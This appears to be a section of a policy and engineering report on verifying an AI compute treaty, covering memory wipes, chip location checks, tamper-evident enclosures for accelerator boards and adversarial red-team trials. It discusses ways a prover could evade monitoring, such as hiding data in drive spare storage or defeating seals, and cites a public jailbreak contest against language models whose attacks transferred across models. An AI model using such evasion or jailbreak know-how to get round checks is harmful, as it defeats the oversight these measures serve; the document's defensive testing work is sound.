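### Memory wipes

A prover could run secret work inside a data center for weeks and keep the results in memory, without sending anything through a tap. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* therefore lists memory wiping as an additional defense. The prover would overwrite all its memory, prove that no earlier data remained, and then reload only approved models.

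The proof works by filling the memory with numbers that the prover can't quickly recalculate. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a version in which the verifier sends a short starting value, from which the prover's machine calculates a long series of numbers, each depending on earlier ones. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. A prover that had kept secret data in one of those locations would have to recalculate the missing number, which should take too long. The whole system has to be wiped at once, because otherwise the prover could move the secret data from one device to another.

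The one-millisecond time limit leaves a narrow margin against cheating. Amodo Design's test processor could do 40,900 steps of the calculation in that time, and recalculating a missing number took at least 65,536 steps. A prover with hashing equipment 1.6 times as fast might pass the test while hiding data. Amodo Design considers a millisecond generous because data center networks respond in microseconds, so a shorter limit could widen the margin. A red team should try to beat the test with specialized hardware.

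Amodo Design ran the full procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and wiped more than 1.9 of its 2 gigabytes of working memory and all of an attached solid-state drive. The firm then measured how fast a server with Nvidia H200 chips could calculate the numbers and scaled the results up to a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system. It estimates that wiping a tray, excluding the drives, would take about 43 minutes. The firm corrected an earlier estimate that had left out part of the security requirement.

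Drives are much slower. Amodo Design filled a one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second, but the speed dropped sharply after the first 12 gigabytes, and the job took about 95 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of drives in a GB200 system would take about 24 hours. This figure is an extrapolation from one drive, though some accounts present it as the time it took to wipe a rack. Writing to several drives in parallel might shorten it considerably.

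Whether 43 minutes is fast enough for a memory wipe depends on how often the verifier needs one. One wipe a day would take up 3 percent of the data center's time. Suppose a treaty also limited each rack to sending 10 megabytes per second. A hidden training run across several racks would need to send model updates between them, and a full update for a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 28 hours. A daily wipe would destroy the update before it was complete. But if developers could compress the updates a hundredfold, each would take 17 minutes, and the verifier would have to wipe more often than current methods could manage.

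The wipe would also leave some memory untouched. Amodo Design aims to keep this under one gigabyte, mainly for the software that runs the wipe. Solid-state drives contain spare storage that a computer can't normally reach, and a prover might hide data there by rewriting a drive's internal software. Network switches have memory too. The simplest solution may be to keep drives out of the AI racks and load approved models from separate storage. Amodo Design plans to study this arrangement.

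### Locating chips

Tests inside a data center don't help if the chips have gone somewhere else. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research center, assessed ways for the US government to find out whether exported chips had been smuggled. It compared methods by whether their results can be verified, how accurate and secure they are, and how easily the government can repeat them. The preferred approach was to time chips' replies to trusted servers and follow up with physical inspections when a reply looks suspicious. The report rated this combination above inventory software, video inspections and asking owners to mail chips in.

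CSET concludes that such a system is feasible at a "non-trivial cost", and that timed replies would be cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows. That supports Ansari's near-term grade for the software version. But CSET also warns that location checks have significant, underappreciated shortcomings. It expects the checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, which is a lower standard than proving that a rival state has no hidden data center.

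CSET recommends letting companies try different methods at first. The US export control agency could then require the best ones. One organization should be responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several changes of owner. An independent operator certified by the agency would run the servers. This arrangement would have to change for a treaty, since China would be unlikely to trust an operator certified only by the United States.

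### Amodo Design's pilot and status report

Combining the components is a separate task. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The firm is still building the pilot and has not published results. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed that includes a red team.

The pilot should show whether DiFR still works when its inputs come from recorded network traffic instead of a researcher's files. Judging whether the pilot has succeeded will be harder, because governments and AI companies haven't said what they want to verify. Amodo Design asks them for guidance and offers several examples that would each need different pass criteria, such as proving that chips are doing only inference or that a company is using a model that has passed certain tests.

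Amodo Design has also graded progress on 17 workstreams that tap-and-recompute verification would need under AI 2040, a plan for the United States and China to slow AI development together. *Fides*, an independent open-source software testbed, summarizes the grades as 4 active, 6 not started, 7 not on track and 1 uncertain. These add up to 18, but *Fides* names only 17 workstreams, so at least one count is wrong.

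The grades for individual workstreams are more informative. People were already working on algorithms for recomputation and on ways around imperfect reproducibility, both of which DiFR addresses. Nobody had started on new types of taps with bandwidth limits, or on making network traffic reproducible. Security for the recomputation servers and defenses against hidden signals were not on track. Memory wiping was the only workstream graded uncertain. Six of the workstreams are entirely physical, including installing taps, shielding the building and auditing its security, so better software can't advance them.

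The bench results also show the most progress in work that a small team can do on rented computers. The table below gives readiness levels for the components, estimated from the published tests and assuming a cooperative operator.

| Component | TRL | Useful next demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recomputation of inference | 4 | Reproduce part of a large training run |
| DiFR | 4 | Check outputs using traffic from a real tap |
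| Traffic fingerprinting | 3 | Keep up with small packets, using an algorithm without a secret key |
| Gateway device | 2 | Build the single-server version |
| Memory wiping | 3 | Wipe a complete AI server, including its drives |

The testers mostly ran the machines themselves, so no operator was trying to falsify a record, bypass a tap or keep data through a wipe. Against a state that was trying to cheat, exact recomputation might keep most of its readiness rating, because the verifier can rerun the work on its own computers. The ratings for taps and memory wipes would drop more, because both depend on equipment inside the prover's building.

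## Tamper-resistant enclosures for AI accelerator boards

An accelerator board is a circuit board that carries an AI chip and its memory, power supply and connectors. Several verification designs add a small processor to the board to report what the chip does. But the prover owns the board and could open the server to alter that processor or feed it false readings. Researchers have proposed sealing the chip and the processor together in an enclosure that detects intrusion. Banks have used sealed computers of this kind for decades, but nobody appears to have published tests of a complete enclosure for an AI accelerator. Researchers disagree about whether a treaty needs such an enclosure.

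### Why roadmaps start with the enclosure

Suppose a counter on each board adds up the FLOP for the example rule. Someone who could reach the counter's circuits might reset it halfway through a training run. The board would then sign a false total with a genuine key, and the verifier would be unable to tell.

*Part II* of a series on flexHEG (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) divides the development work into four projects. The first is a tamper-evident enclosure. The second is the monitoring processor, which relies on the enclosure for its physical security. The third uses that processor to record the chip's computations, and the fourth checks the records against the agreed rules. Teams could work on all four at once, but a verifier couldn't trust the records if the enclosure failed. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a 2025 proposal from a US think tank, also calls for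 an anti-tamper enclosure, and Baker and colleagues include server enclosures among their hardware priorities.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on its purpose under the treaty. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of boards unnoticed. If the chips must also block prohibited work in the future, the enclosure has to disable a chip before an intruder can remove its restrictions, because a broken seal would not deter a state that had openly left the treaty.

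### The guarantee processor

Petrie and Aarne call the monitoring processor a guarantee processor. It has to boot only approved software, keep accurate time, sign its reports and be simple enough for outsiders to audit. They also want it to be about as fast as one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would let it recheck about half a percent of the chip's work.

Small security processors are already common. Intel builds one into many of its processors, and open-source designs exist. The closest precedent is Amazon's Nitro system, which uses network cards as a security barrier around each server. Petrie and Aarne think replacing the network card is the most promising option for engineers who don't work for a chipmaker, because the card handles all traffic to other servers and can read the chip's memory. A server's management module would be easier to replace, but it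 isn't on the main data path, so the owner could more easily give it false readings. A network card would still miss traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's faster connection between neighboring chips.

Rival states might not trust a processor that the other side made. One remedy is to install three processors from different manufacturers and let two outvote the third. Petrie and Aarne warn that this could also let a single compromised processor sabotage the chip.

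### Sensing an intrusion

The best-established sensor is a mesh of fine conductor winding through the walls of the enclosure. A circuit measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or drills through it. Hardware security modules, the sealed computers that protect cryptographic keys for banks and other companies, use this kind of sensing. Card payment terminals erase their keys when someone opens the case. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, the first commercial module that could run any program inside an enclosure that responds to tampering was the IBM 4758, in 1998.

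By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne knew of four products with the highest FIPS 140 rating, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. One is a whole server, according to the vendor's entry in HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, so the method can protect more than a small module. Neither company publishes much about its defenses, which makes the designs hard to copy or judge.

Experts have come to view these products less favorably. In *Interim Report* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. Eight months later, Petrie and Aarne thought a state probably could. They couldn't estimate the cost per device, which matters more for a treaty because a cheater would usually have to open many boards.

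A second type of sensor uses a radio transmitter inside the enclosure and a receiver that measures how the walls and components reflect the signal. A new object or a shifted wall changes the reflections. Radio could protect an enclosure with air holes, which a mesh can't fully cover, but it is much less mature. Researchers had used only metal probes to test the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite. On an accelerator board, the sensor would also have to ignore spinning fans, moving coolant and large swings in temperature.

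Petrie and Aarne describe a third approach that needs no battery. The enclosure's own electrical properties generate a secret key, so damaging the enclosure destroys the key. But recreating the key can take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so the approach would work best alongside a mesh.

### Erasing secrets and disabling the chip

When a hardware security module detects an intrusion, it erases its keys. This would keep an intruder from signing false reports or reading the owner's data. The enclosure also has to reveal the intrusion, or the owner could put the board back into service. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each board send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that inspectors can investigate any board that stops sending it.

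Erasing keys might not stop the chip from computing. Petrie and colleagues propose building thousands or millions of tiny one-way switches into the chip. Once triggered, the switches would permanently block the chip's circuits. The chipmaker would have to include them in the design, but capacitors that send a damaging voltage into the chip, or a layer of material that burns through it, could be added later.

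*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (Security BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes eight tests of using small explosive charges to destroy an older Nvidia chip, the P100. Four destroyed the chip and one knocked it loose, but the other three left it intact or had no clear effect. These results are far too few and too mixed to show that the method is reliable. The tests also did not include a tamper sensor, and the paper leaves making the assembly safe to ship for later work.

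Permanent disabling also endangers the prover, because a rival that learned to trigger the response remotely could destroy all the chips in a data center. Petrie and colleagues list protection against this among their requirements, and a prover would probably refuse the equipment without it.

### Backup power

Active sensors have to keep working while a board is in a truck or a warehouse, or during a power cut. Otherwise an intruder could unplug the board first. Hardware security modules use batteries for this. The flexHEG *Memo* (2024) also suggests supplying power during shipment, as refrigerated transport does, and adding a fail-safe that disables the chip if all power is lost.

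With that fail-safe, a dead battery would destroy a working chip. Petrie and colleagues note that a battery outside the enclosure would be easier to replace, but the design would then need to allow the replacement without triggering a response. A purely tamper-evident enclosure would probably avoid the problem, because it may not need a battery.

### Heat, fast links and repairs

Cooling is a much bigger problem on an accelerator than on a security module. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. If the heat has to pass through a solid cover, the temperature difference across the cover is

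Δ*T* = *PL* / (*kA*),

where *P* is the power, *L* the thickness of the cover, *k* its conductivity and *A* the area of the chip. Petrie and colleagues worked this out for a 700-watt chip with an area of 820 square millimeters under two centimeters of copper. The difference is 42°C, so the chip would run at 62°C if the outside stayed at 20°C. At 1,200 watts and the same area, the difference would be 73°C. A cover two millimeters thick would reduce it to about 7°C but leave much less room for sensors.

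Engineers could instead put the whole cooling plate inside the enclosure and run the coolant pipes through the wall. They could also use a closed loop of liquid inside, with a heat exchanger at the wall. Air cooling needs holes, which Petrie and Aarne would fill with metal foam so that no tool has a straight path to the chip.

Data also has to leave the enclosure, and it needs encryption when it does. Petrie and Aarne estimated how much of an H100's computing power this would take:

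| Traffic to encrypt | Data rate | Share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 gigabytes per second | 11% |
| Between neighboring chips (NVLink) | 900 gigabytes per second | 3% |
| To the wider network | 128 gigabytes per second | 0.5% |

A larger enclosure needs less encryption because more of the fast links stay inside it. Dedicated circuits could reduce the overhead of encryption, and chipmakers have begun to include them. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, encrypts every link among the 72 AI chips in a rack. That removes one of Ansari's reasons for giving trusted execution environments a low grade. These environments still need physical protection, because research in 2025 revealed major weaknesses in existing ones, according to Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure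 Enclave Defenses*.

The need for repairs is a reason to make enclosures small. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, training stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware caused 78 percent of the unexpected stops. If hardware caused the same share of all the stops, every hundred chips would have about 15 hardware faults a year, and a sealed rack of 72 would have about 11. A restart would clear some of these faults, but inspectors would still need a large staff to oversee the opening of every rack several times a year. If each enclosure held one chip, technicians could swap out the whole unit. Alternatively, a sealed rack could contain spare chips, which works better in Nvidia's racks, where chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layout.

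### What a demonstration would have to show

Petrie and colleagues call for a "tolerable" false-alarm rate and tolerable disruption to maintenance, but they don't set the numbers that a gate requires. The pass marks below are illustrative, and the parties to a treaty might choose stricter ones.

| Property | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 300 intrusion attempts of agreed kinds | No misses |
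| False alarms | 3,000 boards running normally for a year | No alarms |
| Shipping | 1,000 sealed boards sent by road and air, with heat, cold, vibration and weeks without outside power | No more than one false alarm, and sensors still pass the detection test |
| Maintenance | Routine replacement of boards, batteries and coolant lines | Inspectors can account for every opened enclosure |
| Inspection by both sides | Each side picks 300 finished units at random and compares them with the published design | No unexplained differences |
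| Performance | Full-power training for several months | Chips stay within their temperature limits, and total costs rise by no more than 2% |

The detection test would show with 95 percent confidence that the sensors catch at least 99 percent of such attempts, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This result would apply only to the kinds of intrusion the testers tried. Most of the trials could use a heater in place of a real chip, which would make them much cheaper.

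The false alarm rate takes longer to measure. If 3,000 boards run for a year without a false alarm, the true rate is probably below one per thousand boards a year. A year-long trial of 100 boards with no false alarms could rule out only rates above about 30 per thousand. A small prototype trial therefore can't show that an enclosure is ready for a large data center.

Inspection has to reassure the verifier that the prover hasn't weakened the enclosure, and the prover that the verifier hasn't hidden a spying device or an off-switch in it. If 1 percent of the units had such a flaw, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The inspectors would still have to recognize the flaw, and they couldn't find a weakness that a state had built into the published design itself, a risk Petrie and Aarne raise.

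The 2 percent cost limit comes from Petrie and Aarne's rough guess at what developers would accept in ordinary conditions. They thought developers might accept 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with strong political support.

### False alarms in a cluster of 100,000 boards

Nobody has published a measured false-alarm rate for an accelerator enclosure, so the rates in this table are assumptions. Each board carries one chip worth $30,000. The last column is calculated for a year in which a state opens ten boards and the sensors detect all ten openings.

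| False alarms per 1,000 boards a year | False alarms a year in the cluster | Average time between them | Yearly loss if each one destroys a chip | Share of all alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 weeks | $300,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 4 days | $3 million | 9% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9 hours | $30 million | 1% |

Even the highest rate would barely disrupt the work. If Llama 3's interruptions scaled with the number of chips, a cluster of this size would already stop about 54 times a day, and the enclosures would add fewer than three stops to that. The financial loss is more serious. At ten false alarms per thousand, the cluster would lose 1 percent of its $3 billion in chips each year, or 4 percent over four years, which exceeds the 2 percent limit. An enclosure that only erased its keys would avoid most of this loss, because the owner could reseal the board after an inspection.

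The political problem may be harder than either of these. At the highest false-alarm rate, 99 out of 100 alarms would be false, so a cheater could easily pass off a real intrusion as a fault. At 0.1 false alarms per thousand boards per year, inspectors would have about 20 alarms a year to investigate and could examine each board in a laboratory. Rates near the bottom of the range are therefore a better target for a treaty. However, showing a rate below 0.1 with the same confidence would take 30,000 boards running for a year without a false alarm.

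These averages also assume that false alarms occur independently. A coolant leak or a power cut could set off hundreds at once, so engineers should cause such failures deliberately during testing.

### Prototypes since 2024

The flexHEG memo's target of prototypes by the end of 2025 depended on a consolidated research effort. In August 2024, the same month as the memo, Petrie and colleagues described work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit. They did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, a flexHEG prototype took detailed power measurements, which tests the monitoring but not the enclosure.

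Other groups have reported activity but few results. A team listed in the PL Network directory writes that it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and other venues, but it gives no test data. TamperSec, a start-up developing enclosures for AI hardware, was looking for engineers to design and prototype them, according to a job advertisement jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong.

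The end-2025 aim therefore appears to have been missed, at least for a complete enclosure. Ansari's April 2026 review found that nobody had fabricated the flexHEG design, although a company or government could have built one in secret. The failure doesn't show that the engineering is impossible, because the consolidated effort may never have started. In 2025, IFP was still asking for such a program, with about $30 million over three years and a first target of a prototype at TRL 5 or 6.

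### Whether a treaty needs enclosures

Ansari argues for tamper evidence on the grounds that thousands of chips would be hard to alter secretly. If a state had altered 1,000 boards in a cluster of 100,000, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If it had altered only 16, the chance would be about 5 percent, but 16 H100s would need five years to reach the example limit.

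This position assumes that inspectors can choose boards freely and that the seals work, but neither is certain. Petrie and Aarne note that attackers have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, and they recommend combining several kinds of protection. Tamper evidence also protects the prover less than the verifier, since a thief might need to open only one board to steal a model's weights.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya would rely on guarding the building, with seals as a useful extra layer. He writes that full protection against tampering by a highly capable state is unlikely in the near future, "if ever". His design needs no mutually trusted chip, but both sides must accept continuous monitoring of the building. The verifier would also install sensors that detect suspicious radio signals and sounds and transmit only an alarm.

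This plan in effect uses the room as the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that an entire data center could serve as one, and a building is easier to adapt than a board because engineers don't have to redesign it for each new chip. But the protection ends when a chip leaves the building. Guards might see someone remove it, but nothing in the chip would stop its new owner from using it. The auditing environment would need even stricter protection, because a leak of a few bits there could matter. Cankaya expects it could be as small as three racks, however.

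The flexHEG *Memo* aims to avoid intrusive access altogether. It argues that chips that check their own compliance would remove the need for chip registries, location checks and "even human inspections". A military that would never admit foreign inspectors might accept such chips. Petrie and colleagues add that a chip that blocks forbidden work prevents the harm, whereas an inspector can only discover it afterward.

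That position makes the most demanding assumptions. The enclosure would have to withstand a state that could work on it in private for years, and Petrie and Aarne doubt that even the best current products could do so. Every relevant chip would need an enclosure, and false alarms would have to be very rare, because nobody would visit to investigate them. The memo also leaves the security of the assembly chain out of its scope. Sealed chips would still require inspections, but at an earlier stage, in the factories.

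For the example rule, tamper evidence with random inspections is the most practical of the three plans wherever states will admit inspectors, because it needs neither permanent guards nor an enclosure that is impossible to defeat. It would also be useful under the other two, as an extra layer for Cankaya's guarded rooms and as a first version of the flexHEG enclosure. Permanent disabling is worth its added risks only if the parties want the limits to hold after one of them expels the inspectors.

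## Adversarial trials as a condition for moving a prototype forward

Passing a test shows little about a sealed enclosure's security if its builders also chose the attacks. The same is true of network taps, classifiers and memory wipes, and builders ran nearly all the published tests of those. Funders or governments could instead require a red-team trial, so that a prototype moves forward only after a separate group has tried to defeat it. Lucid Computing, a startup that develops verification equipment, is preparing a similar trial but has not reported results.

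### How a trial differs from a demonstration

Builders demonstrate that a device works under conditions they choose, whereas in an adversarial trial someone else chooses the conditions and tries to make the device fail. A network tap could pass a demonstration by fingerprinting every packet at full speed for a week. In a trial, people with access to the building would try to send out a file that the tap never recorded. The tap might fail even though all its parts worked as designed.

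Google published a zero-knowledge proof of how well a quantum code-breaking circuit would perform. The security firm Trail of Bits then found flaws in Google's proof software and forged a proof of even better performance. Zero-knowledge proofs are Cankaya's backup plan for checking declared work, so a treaty could also be exposed to flaws in the proof software, even if the mathematics is sound.

An adversarial trial only provides information unless its result affects whether the prototype moves forward, for example by deciding whether a funder pays for the next stage. The parties also have to agree on the criteria for passing before the trial, because afterward the builders will be tempted to dismiss each successful attack as unrealistic.

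### Lucid Computing's testbed

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project inside a government-funded research institute that runs computing clusters for domestic users. Lucid does not name the institute or the government, and it gives no start date. Amodo Design described the testbed as operating in the summer of 2026, so the project may run until about the start of 2028.

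Lucid builds and repairs the equipment. The institute controls the attacks and writes the test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance. Rules requiring the publication of all results, including failures, must be in place before testing begins. If the system withstands the attacks, Lucid considers it ready to become a reference design that others can scale up.

The first version adds equipment to two servers, each with eight H100 chips, while the cluster continues its ordinary work. The equipment should support three claims: where the chips are, what they are doing, and which model they have loaded. It works as follows:

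1. A small controller starts before the server does. It checks the server's firmware, gives the server a cryptographic identity and signs its power readings.
2. Trusted execution environments in the processors and AI chips certify the software and the model.
3. A programmable network card and a traffic limiter restrict what the server can send, and record measurements of the traffic but not its contents.
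4. Another computer in the cluster compares all this evidence with a signed list of declared jobs. It then issues a receipt that is linked to the earlier ones, so that nobody can quietly remove a receipt.

The red team will attack the firmware, the certificates, the power readings, the network routes and the hardware itself. Lucid has published four acceptance targets. The estimate of computing from power readings must come within 10 percent of H100 benchmarks. The system must detect traffic above the approved limit and an unauthorized move of the chips. Lucid must also fix every vulnerability found in the test cycle that rates high or critical on the usual severity scale.

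These targets are too loose for a treaty. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a tenth of the computing power would reach the example limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, so a consistent 10 percent error could hide a forbidden run. The requirement to fix vulnerabilities is easiest to meet if the red team is weak and finds none. Lucid also hasn't said what share of violations the system must detect, how many false alarms it may raise, or how much effort the red team will put in.

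Lucid doesn't claim that the system is good enough for a treaty. The testbed has 16 H100s, the most the draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities, and nobody has worked out how to scale up to 100,000. The system also can't find chips that an operator never declared. The project's most useful product may be its testing method, which Lucid plans to publish as the red team used it. Amodo Design's status report lists red-teaming of recomputation as not started, and Lucid wants to build recomputation prototypes for its partners' clusters so that a red team can attack those too.

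Lucid Computing has a second site, in Sunnyvale, California. Lucid offers qualified researchers free access to the site if they commit to publishing their results, according to its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*. The site has one equipment cabinet and no guaranteed AI chips, so it is better suited to testing power sensors, network equipment and physical security than a whole system.

### Workshops and competitions

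Other events have mostly brought builders together. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* on a two-day workshop in Berkeley that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute initiated. About 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits attended. They mostly agreed on a first product to build, in which the verifier uses devices outside the AI chips and a checking cluster that can send out very little data.

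The participants also discussed which hardware to use for prototype network taps. Programmable network cards are easier to experiment with, but custom reprogrammable chips are more secure. If prototypes had to pass an adversarial trial before moving forward, this choice would matter more, because testing the network card version would reveal little about the security of the chip version.

A larger workshop took place on May 17, 2026, alongside a major computer security conference. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended. It also says that when the adversary is a state, certificates from trusted hardware inside its data center are probably not enough on their own, and that measurements from outside the machines may be harder to manipulate. Lucid's first version relies heavily on evidence from inside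 the servers, so its red team could test this judgment directly.

The competitions most relevant to AI verification have been small or have tested something else. Apart Research's *The Technical AI Governance Challenge* was a weekend event in early 2026 with more than 500 participants worldwide and $2,000 in prizes. Participants built verification tools rather than attacking existing ones. IEEE HOST's *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge*, held in May 2026, was closer to an adversarial trial. Some teams used language models to hide malicious changes in small circuits, and others tried to find them. This resembles sabotage at a chip factory, but the benchmark circuits were far simpler than an AI chip.

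Among published tests of AI verification, Rahman and Tajdari's five rounds of disguise and detection come closest to an adversarial trial. However, the same two researchers did both the disguising and the detecting, so whoever designed the disguises knew how the classifier worked and wanted the paper to succeed.

### Attacking the design on paper first

A laboratory trial wastes money if it exposes a flaw that a careful reader could have found in the written design. Cankaya hopes that *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* will improve through "red-teaming on the drawing board" before anyone attacks the system in a laboratory. He revised the draft after comments from Aaron Scher, Mauricio Baker and others, and asked readers to focus on its threat model, its goals, and its claim that rivals do not need a chip they both trust.

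A reader of the version posted on LessWrong objected that a single unrepeatable component would prevent exact recomputation, and that any software update might introduce one. The reader also expected the changes needed for repeatability to slow honest work as much as forbidden work. The speed objection may be overstated, since the AI company Thinking Machines reports that repeatability slows its training by about 5 percent. The objection about updates is harder to answer, and it means that a recomputation system could pass a trial and then stop working after a later update.

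Reviewers can find missing assumptions, excessive costs and contradictions in a design within days, but not a badly installed cable or a radio signal that leaks from one particular power supply. A sensible order is therefore to review the design, then attack a replica in a laboratory, and only then attack equipment in a working cluster. The red team should be allowed to practice on the replica for as long as it likes, because a state would do the same.

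### What a clean trial can show

Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of defeating the device, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If no attempt succeeds, the 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance equal to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 attempts the bound is 9.5 percent, so a device that never fails in the trial could still have a failure rate of almost one in ten.

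| Independent attempts | Upper bound if none succeeds | Upper bound if one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

If each attempt to defeat a device has a 1 in 20 chance of success, the device has a 21 percent chance of surviving a trial of 30 attempts. If its builder could resubmit it unchanged after each failure, it would have a 70 percent chance of passing within five trials. The parties should therefore count all attempts since the design last changed, not just those in the latest trial.

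Whether a bound of 10 percent is good enough depends on whether failed attempts set off an alarm, which a state that wants to look compliant must avoid. If every failure does, a state whose attack works 10 percent of the time has a 90 percent chance of being caught on its first try. If failures leave no trace, the state can try 22 times and have a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A red team should therefore record whether the device detected each failed attempt.

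The attempts also have to be independent, but in practice they rarely are. If a team's 30 attempts are all variations on three ideas, the effective number may be closer to three, for which the bound is 63 percent.

The best data on how attackers learn come from contests against AI models. In March and April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and the company Gray Swan invited the public to try to make 22 language models break their rules. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 (3.4 percent) succeeded. At that rate, in a trial of 30 attempts, all 30 would fail about 35 percent of the time.

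But the average greatly understated the danger. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou and colleagues used the contest's data to build a set of tests, and its attacks succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time against every system they tried. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. These percentages don't carry over to network taps, which are a different kind of system from language models. But an average would probably understate the danger there too, because an adversary that has learned which attack works has no reason to use the average one.

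The main weakness of the bound is that it applies only to attempts like the ones the testers made. However many times a small team fails to evade detection, the bound does not extend to a state that knows more or spends more. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, for example, missed far more disguises when the evader had studied it. A published result should therefore state the effort behind it, such as "no undetected success in 2,000 hours by six specialists with the full design".

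Organizers can also measure how good the red team is. They can plant flaws in the device and see how many the team finds, or they can hire two teams that don't communicate and compare their findings. If one team finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The teams have found 14 of them, so about six remain. Biologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations. The estimate tends to be too low because both teams will find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

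### Choices in designing a gate

A prover might try to fool a treaty device, and a verifier might use it to steal secrets. One red team should therefore play the prover and another the verifier, with a separate pass mark for each test. Testing for leaks has a precedent in the mock weapons inspections that Britain held at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to find out whether it could prove compliance without exposing confidential information, according to *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026) by Tom Milton, who runs Amodo Design.

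The builder shouldn't pick the red team, and Lucid's arrangement meets that condition. For a treaty, though, the host institute's government might be an ally of one side. Each state would want to pick its own team, and would discount a rival team's report that it found no successful attack, because that team might be saving its best attack for later. At present China might struggle to field a civilian team, because the Berkeley participants found that a treaty-oriented verification community in China is "essentially nonexistent".

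Giving the red team the plans, the source code and several spare devices makes a limited budget go further, because the team would otherwise spend much of its time working out design details that a state could steal or buy. The team also needs permission to destroy some of the devices.

The pass criterion should set a minimum red-team effort and a maximum rate of undetected success, along with limits on false alarms and leaked data. If the criterion were only "no successful attacks", a short trial would be easier to pass. The limits should follow from the rule being verified. Under the example rule, an attack succeeds only if it hides enough computing to matter, so a red team that concealed one chip for an hour would not have defeated the system.

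A prototype should undergo at least a partial retest after any change to its hardware, firmware or surrounding network, and after a new attack on a similar product. For recomputation, this could mean a short automatic test after each software update and a full trial once a year.

The table compares Lucid's published plan with a stricter version that two rival states might accept.

| Choice | Lucid's testbed | Possible gate for a treaty |
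|---|---|---|
| Red team | The host institute has authority | One team from each state and one independent team |
| Access | Two servers in a working cluster | The same, plus full designs, source code and replicas |
| Budget | Not published | Hours and money stated in advance |
| Pass | Four acceptance targets | Maximum rate of undetected success at a stated effort, with limits on false alarms and leaks |
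| Publication | All results, under rules agreed in advance | All results, with a fixed delay for details of unrepaired flaws |
| Retest | No published rule | After any relevant change or new attack |

### Objections to the gate

Secrecy is the most practical obstacle. AI companies won't want hackers near their models, and intelligence agencies won't want to reveal what their hackers can do. Testing the equipment in a research cluster avoids the first problem, but a research cluster is less complicated than a frontier data center. Milton suggests addressing the second problem by developing the equipment in public and bringing in people with state-level cyber experience for the red-teaming. A secret team could report only whether a device had passed or failed. That would satisfy its own government but not the rival one, so each government would have to run its own tests.

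Requiring adversarial trials could also use up much of a small field's money and staff. Milton estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on this kind of verification, and that total spending so far is below £15 million. A good hardware red team would be a large expense relative to that. This is a reason to save full trials for prototypes that have survived a review on paper, but not to skip them, because a flaw found only after deployment could cost far more, as Baker and colleagues' example of replacing flawed chips shows.

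Some people will read a pass in an adversarial trial as proof that a device is secure. Careful wording in a technical report won't prevent this, because ministers will mostly hear the word "passed". It would help to give each result an expiry date and to require anyone quoting it to state how much effort the attackers made. Without trials, though, governments would be left relying on demonstrations, which give false assurance more easily.

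A published report of a successful attack could teach a cheater how to repeat it. This matters little before deployment, since there is nothing yet to cheat and the builders can still change the design. Openness also makes cheating harder, because a state would have to find a weakness that all the public testers had missed. Publishing becomes riskier once the equipment is in hundreds of data centers, because repairs may take months. Testers could then immediately publish the number of attempts, the effort involved and the general kind of weakness, but withhold the method until the repairs are finished or a fixed deadline passes. Without the deadline, a builder could use the delay to hide a bad result.

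## Proposed pilot programs and the order of steps

A red-team trial can show whether a prototype deserves more money, but someone must also decide which prototypes to build first, who pays for them, and when two governments start using them. Several groups published plans for this in 2025 and 2026. Some plans start with a treaty and add verification equipment later, while others build the equipment first to make a treaty possible. The plans also differ on whether China should take part in the first pilots.

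### The request to pace AI research

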